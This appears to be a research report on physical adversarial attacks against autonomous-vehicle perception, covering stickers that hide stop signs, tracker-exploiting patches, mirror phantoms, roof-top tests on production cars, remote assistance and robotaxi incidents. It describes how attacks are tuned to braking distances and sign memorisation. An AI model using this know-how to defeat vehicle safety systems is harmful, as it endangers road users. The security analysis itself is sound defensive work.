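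Another attack, from *Seeing isn't Believing*, failed for a similar reason. It cut YOLO v3's detection rate from 80% to 38% at distances of 20 to 25 metres from the sign. But a car travelling at 30 mph can wait until it is 15 metres away to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames.

The team then redesigned the attacks around the whole system. They used the car's speed and braking to work out the stretch of road where a missed detection matters, and optimised the patterns for that stretch. The success rate there against YOLO v2 rose from 33% to 85%. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the line under the new attacks. The original attacks never made the car cross it in any of these settings.

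| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The dashes mark speeds the team left out because it kept only settings in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. Across the remaining six, violations rose by about 70 percentage points. The zero in the first experiment therefore came largely from aiming attacks at the wrong distances, which an attacker who knows roughly how the car brakes can correct.

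The attack was more effective at higher speed. At 35 mph, the car has to decide whether to stop when it is about 20 metres from the sign, and the redesigned pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 93% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. At 25 mph, the car can wait until it is about 10 metres away, and the pattern worked in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. Even reaching the 10% in the table required a further adjustment to the pattern.

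Braking had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues limited the car to gentle braking at 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's, which delete tracks slightly sooner. With hard braking, it caused none with either tracker. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes 36 metres, and at that distance the original pattern already hid the sign in nearly every frame. Across six combinations of tracker and braking, the original attack caused violations in an average of 18% of runs, so the claim that older attacks have no system-level effect is too strong even within the study.

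The claim also does not hold for other objects. A patterned T-shirt from an earlier study was meant to hide its wearer from detectors. In the same simulator, it led to collisions with the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs without the redesign and 82% with it.

Two features of the method limit what a safety engineer can conclude from it. First, zero violations in ten runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 26%. Second, the simulator dropped each detection independently of the one before. With a 60% miss rate, any six consecutive frames would then all be misses only 5% of the time. A real sticker at a given distance and angle probably fools a detector for several frames in a row or not at all, which would make long gaps, and deleted tracks, more common than in the simulation. Long runs of detections would also be more common, so the net effect is uncertain.

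The earlier case study, in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), is a partial check because it rendered the altered signs inside the simulator and ran a detector on the resulting images. It tested three stop-sign attacks at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three lighting and three weather conditions. All three attacks were very effective at the component level, but two never caused a stop-sign violation, and the third did so only at 10 mph.

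That third attack worked best within 10 metres of the sign. By then a car at normal speed was already tracking the sign, and it covered the last 10 metres too quickly for the tracker to delete the track. At 10 mph the car takes more than two seconds to cover that distance, so the detector has many more frames in which to miss the sign. Slowing down therefore exposes a car to patterns that work close up, although it protects against those that work at long range.

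Shen and colleagues also compared their simulator with 20 real drives past one of the signs. The detection results correlated at 0.75 on average, a good but inexact match. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap that the 2023 study found as a central reason for testing attacks on physical hardware with the whole system running.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

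Researchers can inspect the tracker and planner of a simulated car, but manufacturers keep those of production cars secret. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four production models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They do not say which result belongs to which model.

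Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, with one car doing both, giving five pairings of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks and developed each on two substitute models, because they had no access to the cars' own software. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations three times at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park, on sunny afternoons.

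Twenty-eight combinations had no effect. The other two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for the same attacks transferred between research models. Their figures were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

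Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that recognises both kinds of sign. No attack hid a speed limit sign from any car. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maker may have tuned the detector differently for different signs, but they could not inspect it to check.

The 6.67% is the share of combinations that worked, not the chance that an attack will work on a given car. The owner of the vulnerable model faces two attacks that never failed. The 6.67% also measures something slightly different from the 51.6%, which the earlier researchers based on model outputs rather than on what a car displayed.

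The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car each brand sold, but the team tested only one model per brand, and other models may use different cameras and software. A fleet operator, whose cars share their software, would learn more from the two combinations that always worked.

### Signs that stay in memory

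To explain the low success rate, Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars keep a detected sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the spot where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds. The fourth no longer did after 20 seconds.

The researchers call this spatial memorisation. The car stores a detected sign with its position and drops it only after passing that position, however long that takes, whereas an ordinary track expires within a few seconds. This design suits speed-limit signs because a limit applies from the point where the sign stands. The tested cars displayed a new limit only as they drove past the sign.

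Memory of this kind makes a real sign harder to hide. The attack has to work along the whole approach, because one detection puts the sign in memory until the car has passed. Memory also makes a false sign easier to plant, because the attacker needs only one false detection.

Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Let d be the distance over which the car could detect the sign, v its speed, and t the time it needs to detect and store one. The approach then contains m = d/vt segments, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If hⱼ is the success rate of a hiding attack in segment j, and aⱼ that of an appearing attack, the system-level rates are:

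SysHA = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

SysHA is the chance that the hiding attack succeeds in every segment. SysAA is the chance that the appearing attack does not fail in all of them. Researchers usually measure success in distance bands of their own choosing, so the published version takes the rate fᵢ from each of n bands and raises it to a power that converts bands into segments:

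SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/nvt)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt)

Suppose each attack succeeds half the time in each of five segments. The hiding attack has to succeed in all five, so it works in 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of approaches. The appearing attack has to succeed in at least one, so it works in 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A paper that averaged over frames would report 50% for both.

The formulas change the ranking of published attacks. With full knowledge of the target model, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeded in 87% of frames on average, about three times the rate of the appearing attack from the same paper. The hiding attack scores 45% under SysHA, while the appearing attack scores 88% under SysAA. Two other hiding attacks fall from around 50% of frames to between 5% and 7% under SysHA. When the researchers moved the three hiding attacks to models the attacker had not seen, the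 average fell from 39% to 13%.

Neither formula covers an attack that makes the car read one sign as another, because the outcome depends on whether later readings overwrite earlier ones. If the car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to fool it while it is still far from the sign. If each new reading replaces the previous one, the last reading before the sign determines which speed limit the car displays.

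### Does memory explain the failures?

The 13% is not far from the 6.67% on the roof, and Wang and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that memorisation may be a major factor. The results for individual cars support that explanation less than the averages do. The car that does not memorise signs should have been the easiest to fool, but all six attacks on its stop sign failed, and the only car the attacks did fool was one that memorises signs.

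The researchers built the patterns on substitute models, so a simpler explanation for both cars' results is that most of the patterns may not have fooled the cars' real detectors at any distance. Memorisation would then have had little effect. Data from only two cars that recognise stop signs are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, and both may be partly true.

The formulas also assume that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. But the same model reads the same sticker throughout the approach, so the outcomes can be correlated. In the extreme case, the sticker has a 50% chance of fooling the car in every segment and a 50% chance of fooling it in none. The success rate in each segment is still 50%, but the hiding and appearing attacks now each succeed in 50% of approaches, instead of 3% and 97% respectively.

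The cars behaved more like this extreme case. Each combination worked in all three runs or in none. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, about one combination in 500 would work all three times, but two of the 30 did. SysHA is therefore risky to use in a safety case, because it can make a hiding attack look much rarer than it is. Anyone who uses it would need to show from recorded approaches that misses at different distances are independent.

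Speed is another reason for caution. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs a second to store it. The approach then contains about 22 one-second segments at 5 mph and about four at 30 mph. By the formula, an attack that succeeds in 90% of segments would hide the sign in 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. Any protection that memorisation gave the cars on the roof would therefore be much weaker at normal road speeds.

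Wang and colleagues counted an attack on a stop sign as successful if the car's dashboard did not show the sign before the car reached it. A human drove throughout. The display is a reasonable measure for a driver-assistance feature, but it does not show whether the car would have braked. None of the four cars was a Level 4 vehicle. The team found no evidence that these cars check signs against a map, and a map could not have listed a temporary sign on a roof.

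### Tests on complete driving software

Later studies have attacked software that does the whole driving task, though none of those described below involved driving a Level 4 car past an altered stop sign.

Ma and colleagues built an image generator that makes designs detectors mistake for traffic signs. They tested the idea behind SysAA almost directly by placing false stop signs in a simulated street and making ten runs with each design. The car stopped in every run with their own design but in none with three designs from older methods, even though detectors recognised some of those at close range. In a comparison on real footage, the detector recognised the new design from 30 metres but one of the older designs only from about 15.

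A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on a dashboard but not to stop a car, which has to detect the sign while it still has time to react. The distance at which a false detection occurs matters for planning, just as it does for a missed detection. Intermittent detection may still be enough in a car that memorises signs. At night the new stop-sign design fooled the detector in only 48% of frames, but Ma and colleagues expect memorisation to raise that to 100% at system level.

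An attacker can also exploit the tracker's persistence. The patch in *ControlLoc*, placed on the back of a vehicle, makes the detector draw the vehicle's box slightly to one side for a few frames, rather than hiding the vehicle for 60. The tracker matches the shifted box to the existing track, estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways, and keeps predicting that motion after the attack has ended. A vehicle directly ahead can seem to move out of the lane, or a parked one can seem to move into it.

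In tests with a real vehicle carrying the patch, the attack misled the perception software 77.5% of the time on average. In a simulator running the complete Apollo system, it caused collisions or needless emergency stops in 81.3% of runs. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker. The attack needs only a brief error to start, so the usual argument that tracking filters out brief errors does not apply to it.

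*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces errors through the stages of a vehicle's software across 121 papers and finds the same double effect. Tracking can turn an intermittent false detection into a continuous one, and prediction can turn a distant error into an immediate one. For example, modern lidar sensors make it difficult to spoof an object within five metres of the car, but a false vehicle farther away, moving towards the car's path, may make the planner brake hard because the prediction stage extends its motion into a collision.

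In the most realistic test, Yahia and colleagues let Autoware drive a Kia Soul towards mirrors arranged to create a phantom obstacle. The car travelled at 8 km/h with all of Autoware's planning and control software active and a safety driver aboard. It stopped in every successful attack. Depending on the arrangement of the mirrors, the phantom appeared well before a turn, at its start, or only a few metres from the car. The car braked hardest when the phantom appeared only a few metres away.

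Autoware's planner worked as intended in each case, because stopping for an obstacle in the path is correct. The software treated the phantom as an obstacle even when the detector could not classify it and labelled it unknown. The team also used mirrors to remove a real traffic cone from Autoware's map of its surroundings, but did not report letting the car drive itself towards the cone. The physical evidence on complete driving software therefore shows unnecessary stops, at walking pace or a little above, but no missed ones.

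Some newer designs have no separate tracker to filter or prolong an error. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three competition entries for the CARLA simulator. In each entry, one learned model turns camera images into a planned path or directly into steering and braking. The attacks placed printed patterns in the simulated scene and did not alter the driving software. The attacker knew the learned model but not the rest of the software.

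Patterns meant to stop the car often worked on more than one entry. Patterns meant to steer it off course were less reliable, even when they made the model predict the wrong path, because other parts of the software could override the model. Two of the entries compare the model's path with the next point on a satellite-navigation route and steer by the route if the two differ too much. The controller that turns a path into steering commands could also cancel out the attack. The route check works because the route is an independent source for the car's direction, but a route doesn't show where the car must stop for a sign unless somebody has recorded the sign.

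## What changes when no human is ready to take over

A human drove throughout the tests of production cars on the car-park roof, so nobody was in danger when a sign failed to appear on the dashboard. The safety argument for a driver-assistance system also relies on a human driver. The maker of a driverless car has to support several of the claims in that argument another way.

### The driver as a second reader

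At Level 2, a maker can argue that the car will stop at a stop sign because either the system or the driver will brake. A sticker that fools the detector does not keep a person from reading the sign, so the two failures are roughly independent and the maker can multiply their probabilities:

P(car crosses the line) = P(system misses the sign) × P(driver fails to brake)

In the earlier example, a fleet passes an altered sign 200 times a day and misses it half the time. If drivers correct 19 of every 20 misses, five cars a day cross the stop line, compared with 100 if the cars have no drivers. The figure of 19 in 20 is an assumption, and it would be lower for drivers who have seen the system stop correctly so often that they no longer check.

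Level 3 already removes most of the protection a human driver provides against perception errors, because a misread sign doesn't trigger a request to take over. Level 4 also removes the fallback driver, so nobody aboard is required to notice a missed sign, end an unnecessary stop, or move the car out of an ambulance's way.

### Two seconds at 35 mph

Suppose a car travelling at 35 mph, or 15.6 metres a second, first recognises a stop sign 30 metres before the line. At that speed it will reach the line in 1.9 seconds. Hard braking takes 20.4 metres, so the car has 9.6 metres, or 0.6 seconds, before it must brake. Gentle braking takes 36 metres, so it would not stop the car before the line.

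At 20 frames a second, a tracker that needs four detections in a row uses 0.15 of those 0.6 seconds, so an attack that interrupts the detections for another half-second makes the car overshoot the line. If the car starts braking hard only 10 metres from the line, it still crosses at 25 mph.

A Level 2 driver who waits for the system does little better. If they expect gentle braking to begin at 36 metres and feel nothing, they have one second left to notice and brake hard. The driver's main advantage is that they can read the sign from much farther away, which gives them more time. A request for a Level 3 driver to take over would come far too late, because a car at this speed travels 156 metres during the ten seconds' warning that Mercedes-Benz gave.

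### Help that the car has to request

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ people who can assist from a distance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers its request. Zoox wrote that its staff are not "in the loop" until the driving system sends a request. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them a request. As a last resort they may drive the car remotely, but they can take control only at 2 mph or below and cannot exceed 10 mph.

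Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car can request advice from a human agent. A car approaching an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, for example, might send a question about which lane they close. The agent looks at the camera feeds and answers, but the driving system can reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that agents do not continuously monitor vehicles. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

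This arrangement is weak against attacks on perception because the driving system has to start the exchange. It sends a request when it computes that a situation is ambiguous, so it does not send one for a sign it has misread with high confidence. If an attack hides the sign from the software completely, the software records the junction as having no sign. In both cases no agent receives the picture, although almost any agent would recognise the sign at a glance.

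Advice from a remote agent would rarely arrive in time anyway. Waymo told the senator that advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". The median delay on the connection is 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so the round trip alone would take 0.3 or 0.5 of the 0.6 seconds available in the example above.

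The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* treats this delay as a safety risk and criticises the companies for setting their own limits. A faster connection would help a car that is waiting for an answer, but not one that has misread a sign without requesting help. The report also criticises all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their staff help. The public should probably have that number, but it would be hard to interpret here, because a falling rate of requests could mean that the cars make fewer errors or that they make more of them with high confidence and so don't request help.

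Remote agents also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Every company had assured the senator that its system would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites this case as a reason to doubt that.

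In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to the companies' wording. He argues that a vehicle can be "in charge" of the driving task while a human still performs some of it. In Austin, the agent's answer determined whether the car moved. A safety case that covers such situations needs evidence about agents as well as software, but neither kind of evidence can show that somebody will catch a perception error that the software makes with high confidence.

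### What a limited domain is worth

Makers of Level 4 cars cannot rely on a driver to take over, but they can choose where their cars go, which partly makes up for it. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British transport department on low-speed automated vehicles, recommends tying each safety case to a named route or area. The operator would review that area for hazards, and much of the testing would take place there. Tests in Greenwich and Coventry, for example, would not be enough to win approval for Milton Keynes.

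Limiting driverless cars to a fixed area greatly narrows the safety claim about stop signs. A company can survey the area and map every permanent stop sign, so its cars have a source of information that stickers on the signs do not change. Its cars can pass the same signs every day, and the company can compare what they detect with the map. It can also fit more sensors than a private buyer might pay for, and inspect them at a depot.

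If someone reports an altered sign, the operator can also route its cars around that junction within its existing domain, or suspend service in the district. But it must first learn about the problem, and responding takes time. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, requests for help rose sharply at about 5 pm and it suspended service at about 5:55 pm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows that reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Cars that confidently misread altered signs would not request help, so the operator would not see even this rise in requests.

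Level 4 does not guarantee any of these advantages. A Level 4 car may rely on cameras alone, and a company may run its service without a detailed map. Under Level 4, the maker can use such limits in its safety case but still has to show that they work.

A Level 5 safety case cannot rely on limits to where the car drives. The car must handle roads nobody has mapped for it and signs its makers never photographed. The maker cannot exclude a junction with a stop sign that has stickers on it, because a human could still reasonably drive there.

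The maker of a Level 5 car also cannot exclude places that suit an attacker. At a quiet rural crossroads, few people would see someone altering a sign or report it afterwards. A robotaxi fleet might pass a city sign hundreds of times a day, giving its operator many chances to notice that detections have changed, but a Level 5 car might be the only one of its kind to use the rural road that month.

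HORIBA MIRA concluded that roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals to be practicable in the foreseeable future. That conclusion was about ordinary variation, not attacks. Better perception could reduce ordinary errors on unfamiliar roads, but it would not give the maker any control over where an attack takes place.

### One weakness, one update

Cars with the same software can repeat each other's mistakes. Human drivers make mistakes for their own reasons, so one driver's error at a junction does not mean that the next driver will repeat it. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed truck would move. Nobody had planned the situation, but an altered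 sign would exploit this shared weakness, because it would stay in place while one car after another arrived with the same model.

The company began installing a correction nine days after the Phoenix collisions and had updated its whole fleet by day 32. A carmaker that needs private owners to bring in their vehicles would struggle to do this as quickly.

A later recall shows both effects in more detail. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, a software release in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then moved off while its stop arm was still out. All 3,067 cars had the fault. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October, and installed a correction in every car between 5 and 17 November.

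Installing the updates took 12 days, but 56 days passed between the first known case and the last update. An attack would probably lengthen the period before installation, because ordinary stop signs don't have cameras like those on the Austin school bus, which filmed the cars that passed it.

An update also removes only the cause that engineers have found. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the Austin school district counted 24 violations, some after the update and the recall. The January case began when an agent gave a wrong answer, which the fix for the earlier fault could not have prevented. Similarly, a company might train the model in all its cars to resist one sticker pattern and leave them all vulnerable to another.

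### Four kinds of harm

A safety case has to treat the possible outcomes separately, because a driver is a better safeguard against some than others.

| Harm | How an attack could cause it | What an attentive driver would usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car misses a sign or obstacle and enters someone's path | Prevent it, if the hazard is visible in time |
| Traffic violation | The car misses a sign, but nobody is in the way | Prevent it |
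| Needless emergency stop | The car detects a false sign or obstacle | Cut it short, often after braking has begun |
| Many cars immobilised | One condition makes many cars stop and wait | Prevent it by driving on |

A missed stop sign can lead to a collision or only to a violation, depending on who is crossing and whether the car detects them. According to Waymo's recall report, its cars broke the law around school buses, but the sensors and software for avoiding people still worked, and no collision followed. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations. Human drivers don't always stop either, and five other vehicles passed the same Austin bus in January.

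A needless stop can cause a collision from behind. The car may brake hard before a driver can react, but the driver can then see that the road ahead is clear and drive on. A driverless car may stay stopped until the false detection disappears or a remote agent replies. Remote assistance is more useful here than when the car misses a sign, because a stopped car can wait for a reply.

That remedy can fail when many cars need it at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an agent's confirmation that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo's filing to the commission lists 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes,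 some of them due to ordinary congestion. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cars that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve by hand.

One stopped car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to solve if the company manages each car separately. Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman called it an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

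The power cut was an accident and affected nearly a third of the city, far more than anyone could affect with a few stickers. Still, it shows that an attack could succeed by making cars uncertain, without making them misread anything, if it affected enough of them to overload the people who answer their requests for help. With drivers aboard, most of the cars could have taken turns at the junctions where the lights were out, and the drivers could have moved them out of the ambulance's way.

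Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they send fewer requests, which should prevent the same backlog. But humans check fewer junctions as a result, so the company needs more confidence in what the cars detect there.

### More exposed or harder to fool

The argument that driverless cars are more exposed is based largely on how they work. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue that perception errors pass directly into planning and control "with limited or no human oversight", and that later stages can amplify them. They think the danger grows as manufacturers move to cameras alone and to single networks that turn images into driving commands. Their survey of 237 papers shows that attacks on individual components exist and that there is a path by which they could affect braking, but it does not measure how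 often attacks do so in commercial driverless cars.

*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds that attack studies generally evaluate the attack's immediate goal, such as hiding an object, and seldom establish when the car would do something dangerous. It also finds that defences are usually hard to prove secure and often fail against new attacks.

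Operators answer that their cars have more ways to detect an error than driver-assistance systems do. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes redundant computers, sensors and software, and reports that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. The crash record is good evidence of safety in ordinary traffic but not under attack, since those miles included few attacks, if any. The operators' argument has more direct support from the experiments in which lidar spoofing failed once a system also used cameras, although later attacks succeeded against both sensors together.

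Both positions can be right, because one concerns the chance of fooling the system and the other concerns what happens afterwards. Let f₂ and f₄ be the shares of approaches in which an attack makes a Level 2 and a Level 4 system miss a sign, and let u be the share of Level 2 misses that the driver fails to correct. The driverless car is safer against that attack only if:

f₄ < f₂ × u

If drivers correct 19 misses in 20, u is 0.05, and the Level 4 system has to be more than 20 times harder to fool. If drivers are less attentive, u is higher and the required margin is smaller. The roof tests give a rough idea of f₂ for a few cars and old attacks, but none of the road tests described so far measured f₄ for a stop sign.

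The operators' argument is stronger for obstacles than for signs, because the extra sensors cannot read signs. When a road crew puts up a temporary stop sign that is not yet on the map, a driverless car has only its camera to read it, whereas a Level 2 car also has a driver.

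## Warnings about driverless cars and what has happened on the road

In 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, warned that attacks on perception might move beyond the laboratory as more highly automated cars reached the road. Their report, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, described the attacks known at the time as theory and controlled experiments, but added that wider deployment "could quickly change this picture".

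### What public bodies have recommended

Dede and colleagues examined five hypothetical attacks. In the first, someone puts stickers on a road sign or lane marking, or projects light onto it, so that passing cars misread it. The researchers rated the impact as medium to high because the misreading could kill people inside or outside the car. Road crews could restore a sign within hours of learning about the alteration, but people might not notice it until after a crash.

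They rated the risk of this attack spreading as low, since an altered sign affects only the cars that pass it. They gave break-ins over the internet a high rating because one intruder could reach a whole fleet. The first rating fits a single sign but may be too low when every car in a fleet runs the same model, because an attacker who finds a pattern that works can put up copies at other junctions.

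In another scenario, an attacker exploits the way a company corrects its cars' mistakes. The attacker puts up signs shaped like stop signs but with the word "SHOP" on them. Cars stop for them, staff who review these stops teach the model to drive on, and an update installs the change in every car. The attacker can then make cars ignore a real stop sign by changing one letter. Fast updates normally help an operator remove a weakness, but here they would spread one. Dede and colleagues expect that careful checks on the staff's corrections would easily catch the attack.

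They made five recommendations to the industry:

- Test the security of models and data throughout a vehicle's life, and not only during development.
- Apply security policies to every supplier, including suppliers of ready-trained models.
- Build security into AI functions from the start of the design.
- Prepare for incidents, with response plans and practice exercises.
- Put experts in cars, machine learning and security on the same team.

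For altered signs, they suggested making the model more robust, adding sensors, comparing each sign with a digital map, and sending sign information to cars by radio. They noted that nobody had yet developed a way for cars to verify that a sign is genuine. None of the five recommendations sets a level of robustness that a maker must reach, so a company could follow them all and still not know whether its cars were safe enough to run without drivers.

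The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later gave similar advice. Its *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) states that manufacturers "should consider" the risks of sensor manipulation, including altered road signs, lidar spoofing and camera blinding. The guidance is voluntary and applies to all motor vehicles, with no stricter expectation for driverless ones. As evidence for the risks from altered signs and false detections, NHTSA cites two experiments by private security laboratories, both on Teslas with a person at the wheel.

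### Tests on production cars

In the earlier of the two experiments, researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, put stickers on the road that Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, treated as lane markings (Tencent Keen Security Lab, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, 2019). The car was a Model S, and the lab gives a 2018 software version for another test in the same study.

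Tencent Keen Security Lab wrote that the stickers caused the car to enter the oncoming lane, but Dede and colleagues note that the lab had not yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions. Tesla replied that the finding was "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot". InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla praised the lab's effort but declined to pay it a reward for finding the flaw.

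Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* thought the test raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. The lab pointed out that a car driving itself on open roads has to recognise an oncoming lane. Tesla's answer would no longer work at Level 4.

A second test in 2019 used printed speed limit signs. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), from the automotive security unit of Harman, a car-electronics supplier, tested whether signs developed on their own classifiers would also fool a sign reader they could not inspect. They drove a production car round a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network.

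About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The team had expected fewer than 5% of its designs to transfer, but it printed only the most promising ones. It generated about 1,500 designs, displayed them on a television, photographed the screen from many angles, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than nine views out of ten. It then chose the final signs by hand. This selection may partly explain why the success rate was so much higher than the 6.67% in the later roof-top test of four cars. An attacker can select signs in the same way and needs only one that works.

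Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a failed attack if the system did not react to it, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a valid defence. That is sensible for a dashboard display, but for a driverless car, missing a real speed limit could be as dangerous as misreading it. Some signs froze the sign reader for about a minute, for reasons the team could not determine, and the team counted these as successful attacks.

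Dede and colleagues later wrote that the altered signs caused "unexpected behaviours of the vehicle". In the original study, the unexpected behaviour was that the sign reader froze, and Morgulis and colleagues reported no effect on steering or braking. They did not name the manufacturer or publish a reply from it.

In the best-known demonstration, published in February 2020, the security company McAfee made a Tesla speed up by altering a speed limit sign. It tested a 2016 Model S and Model X, which used an older camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers put computer-designed stickers on a 35 mph sign, then removed them one at a time. The camera still read 85 mph when only a short piece of black tape on the "3" remained. With cruise control set to follow the detected limit, the car began accelerating towards 85, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

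The car seems to have accelerated only if the driver double-tapped a lever to switch on cruise control as the car encountered the sign. The researchers also tried a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera, which did not misread the sign, though they called this testing "very limited". The latest Teslas at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read speed limit signs at all.

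McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about four months earlier. Both companies thanked it but had no plans to change the older cars. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports that Tesla did not respond to the press. Mobileye argued that the tape could fool people too, that its camera was designed to assist a driver, and that autonomous vehicles would also rely on other sources, such as maps built from many cars' data.

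Mobileye's first point is doubtful, since McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. Its second is fair for a Level 2 car, but the maker of a Level 4 car cannot rely on it. The third is the most relevant to driverless cars. A car whose map gave the limit as 35 could reject a reading of 85, provided it gave the map enough weight and the sign was not new or temporary.

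In a related test, described in Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used a drone to project a false speed limit onto a building. A Mobileye unit in a Renault then displayed 90 km/h where the limit was 30. That unit only informs the driver, so the car's speed did not change.

Steve Povolny, who led threat research at McAfee, told Beene that attackers would probably not try anything like the tape "until we have truly autonomous vehicles", and hoped makers would have fixed such flaws by then. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, was more worried. She said an attacker does not need access to the car's software: "you just have to access the world that we're in". She wanted regulators to give autonomous cars a "vision test" of how well they detect and respond to real-world situations. Her proposal goes further than the public bodies' advice,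 because a car could fail such a test.

### Cones in San Francisco and Denver

Driverless taxis, the target Povolny had in mind, are now on the road, but the best-documented interference with them has involved traffic cones. In July 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that opposes the spread of driverless cars, began putting cones on the bonnets of robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company that later left the business. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that they also posted a video explaining the method.

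A driverless car with a traffic cone on its bonnet flashed its orange side lights and did not move, according to NPR's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*. Mission Local (2023) explains that both companies' cars treated cones as a sign of an emergency.

In autumn 2026, after Waymo started its Denver service in September, a man there pulled his Toyota Corolla in front of a robotaxi to make it stop, placed cones around it, and threw eggs at it. Stumpf reports about 30 eggings by early December in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Waymo had to take cars out of service for cleaning and estimated its costs at up to $2,000.

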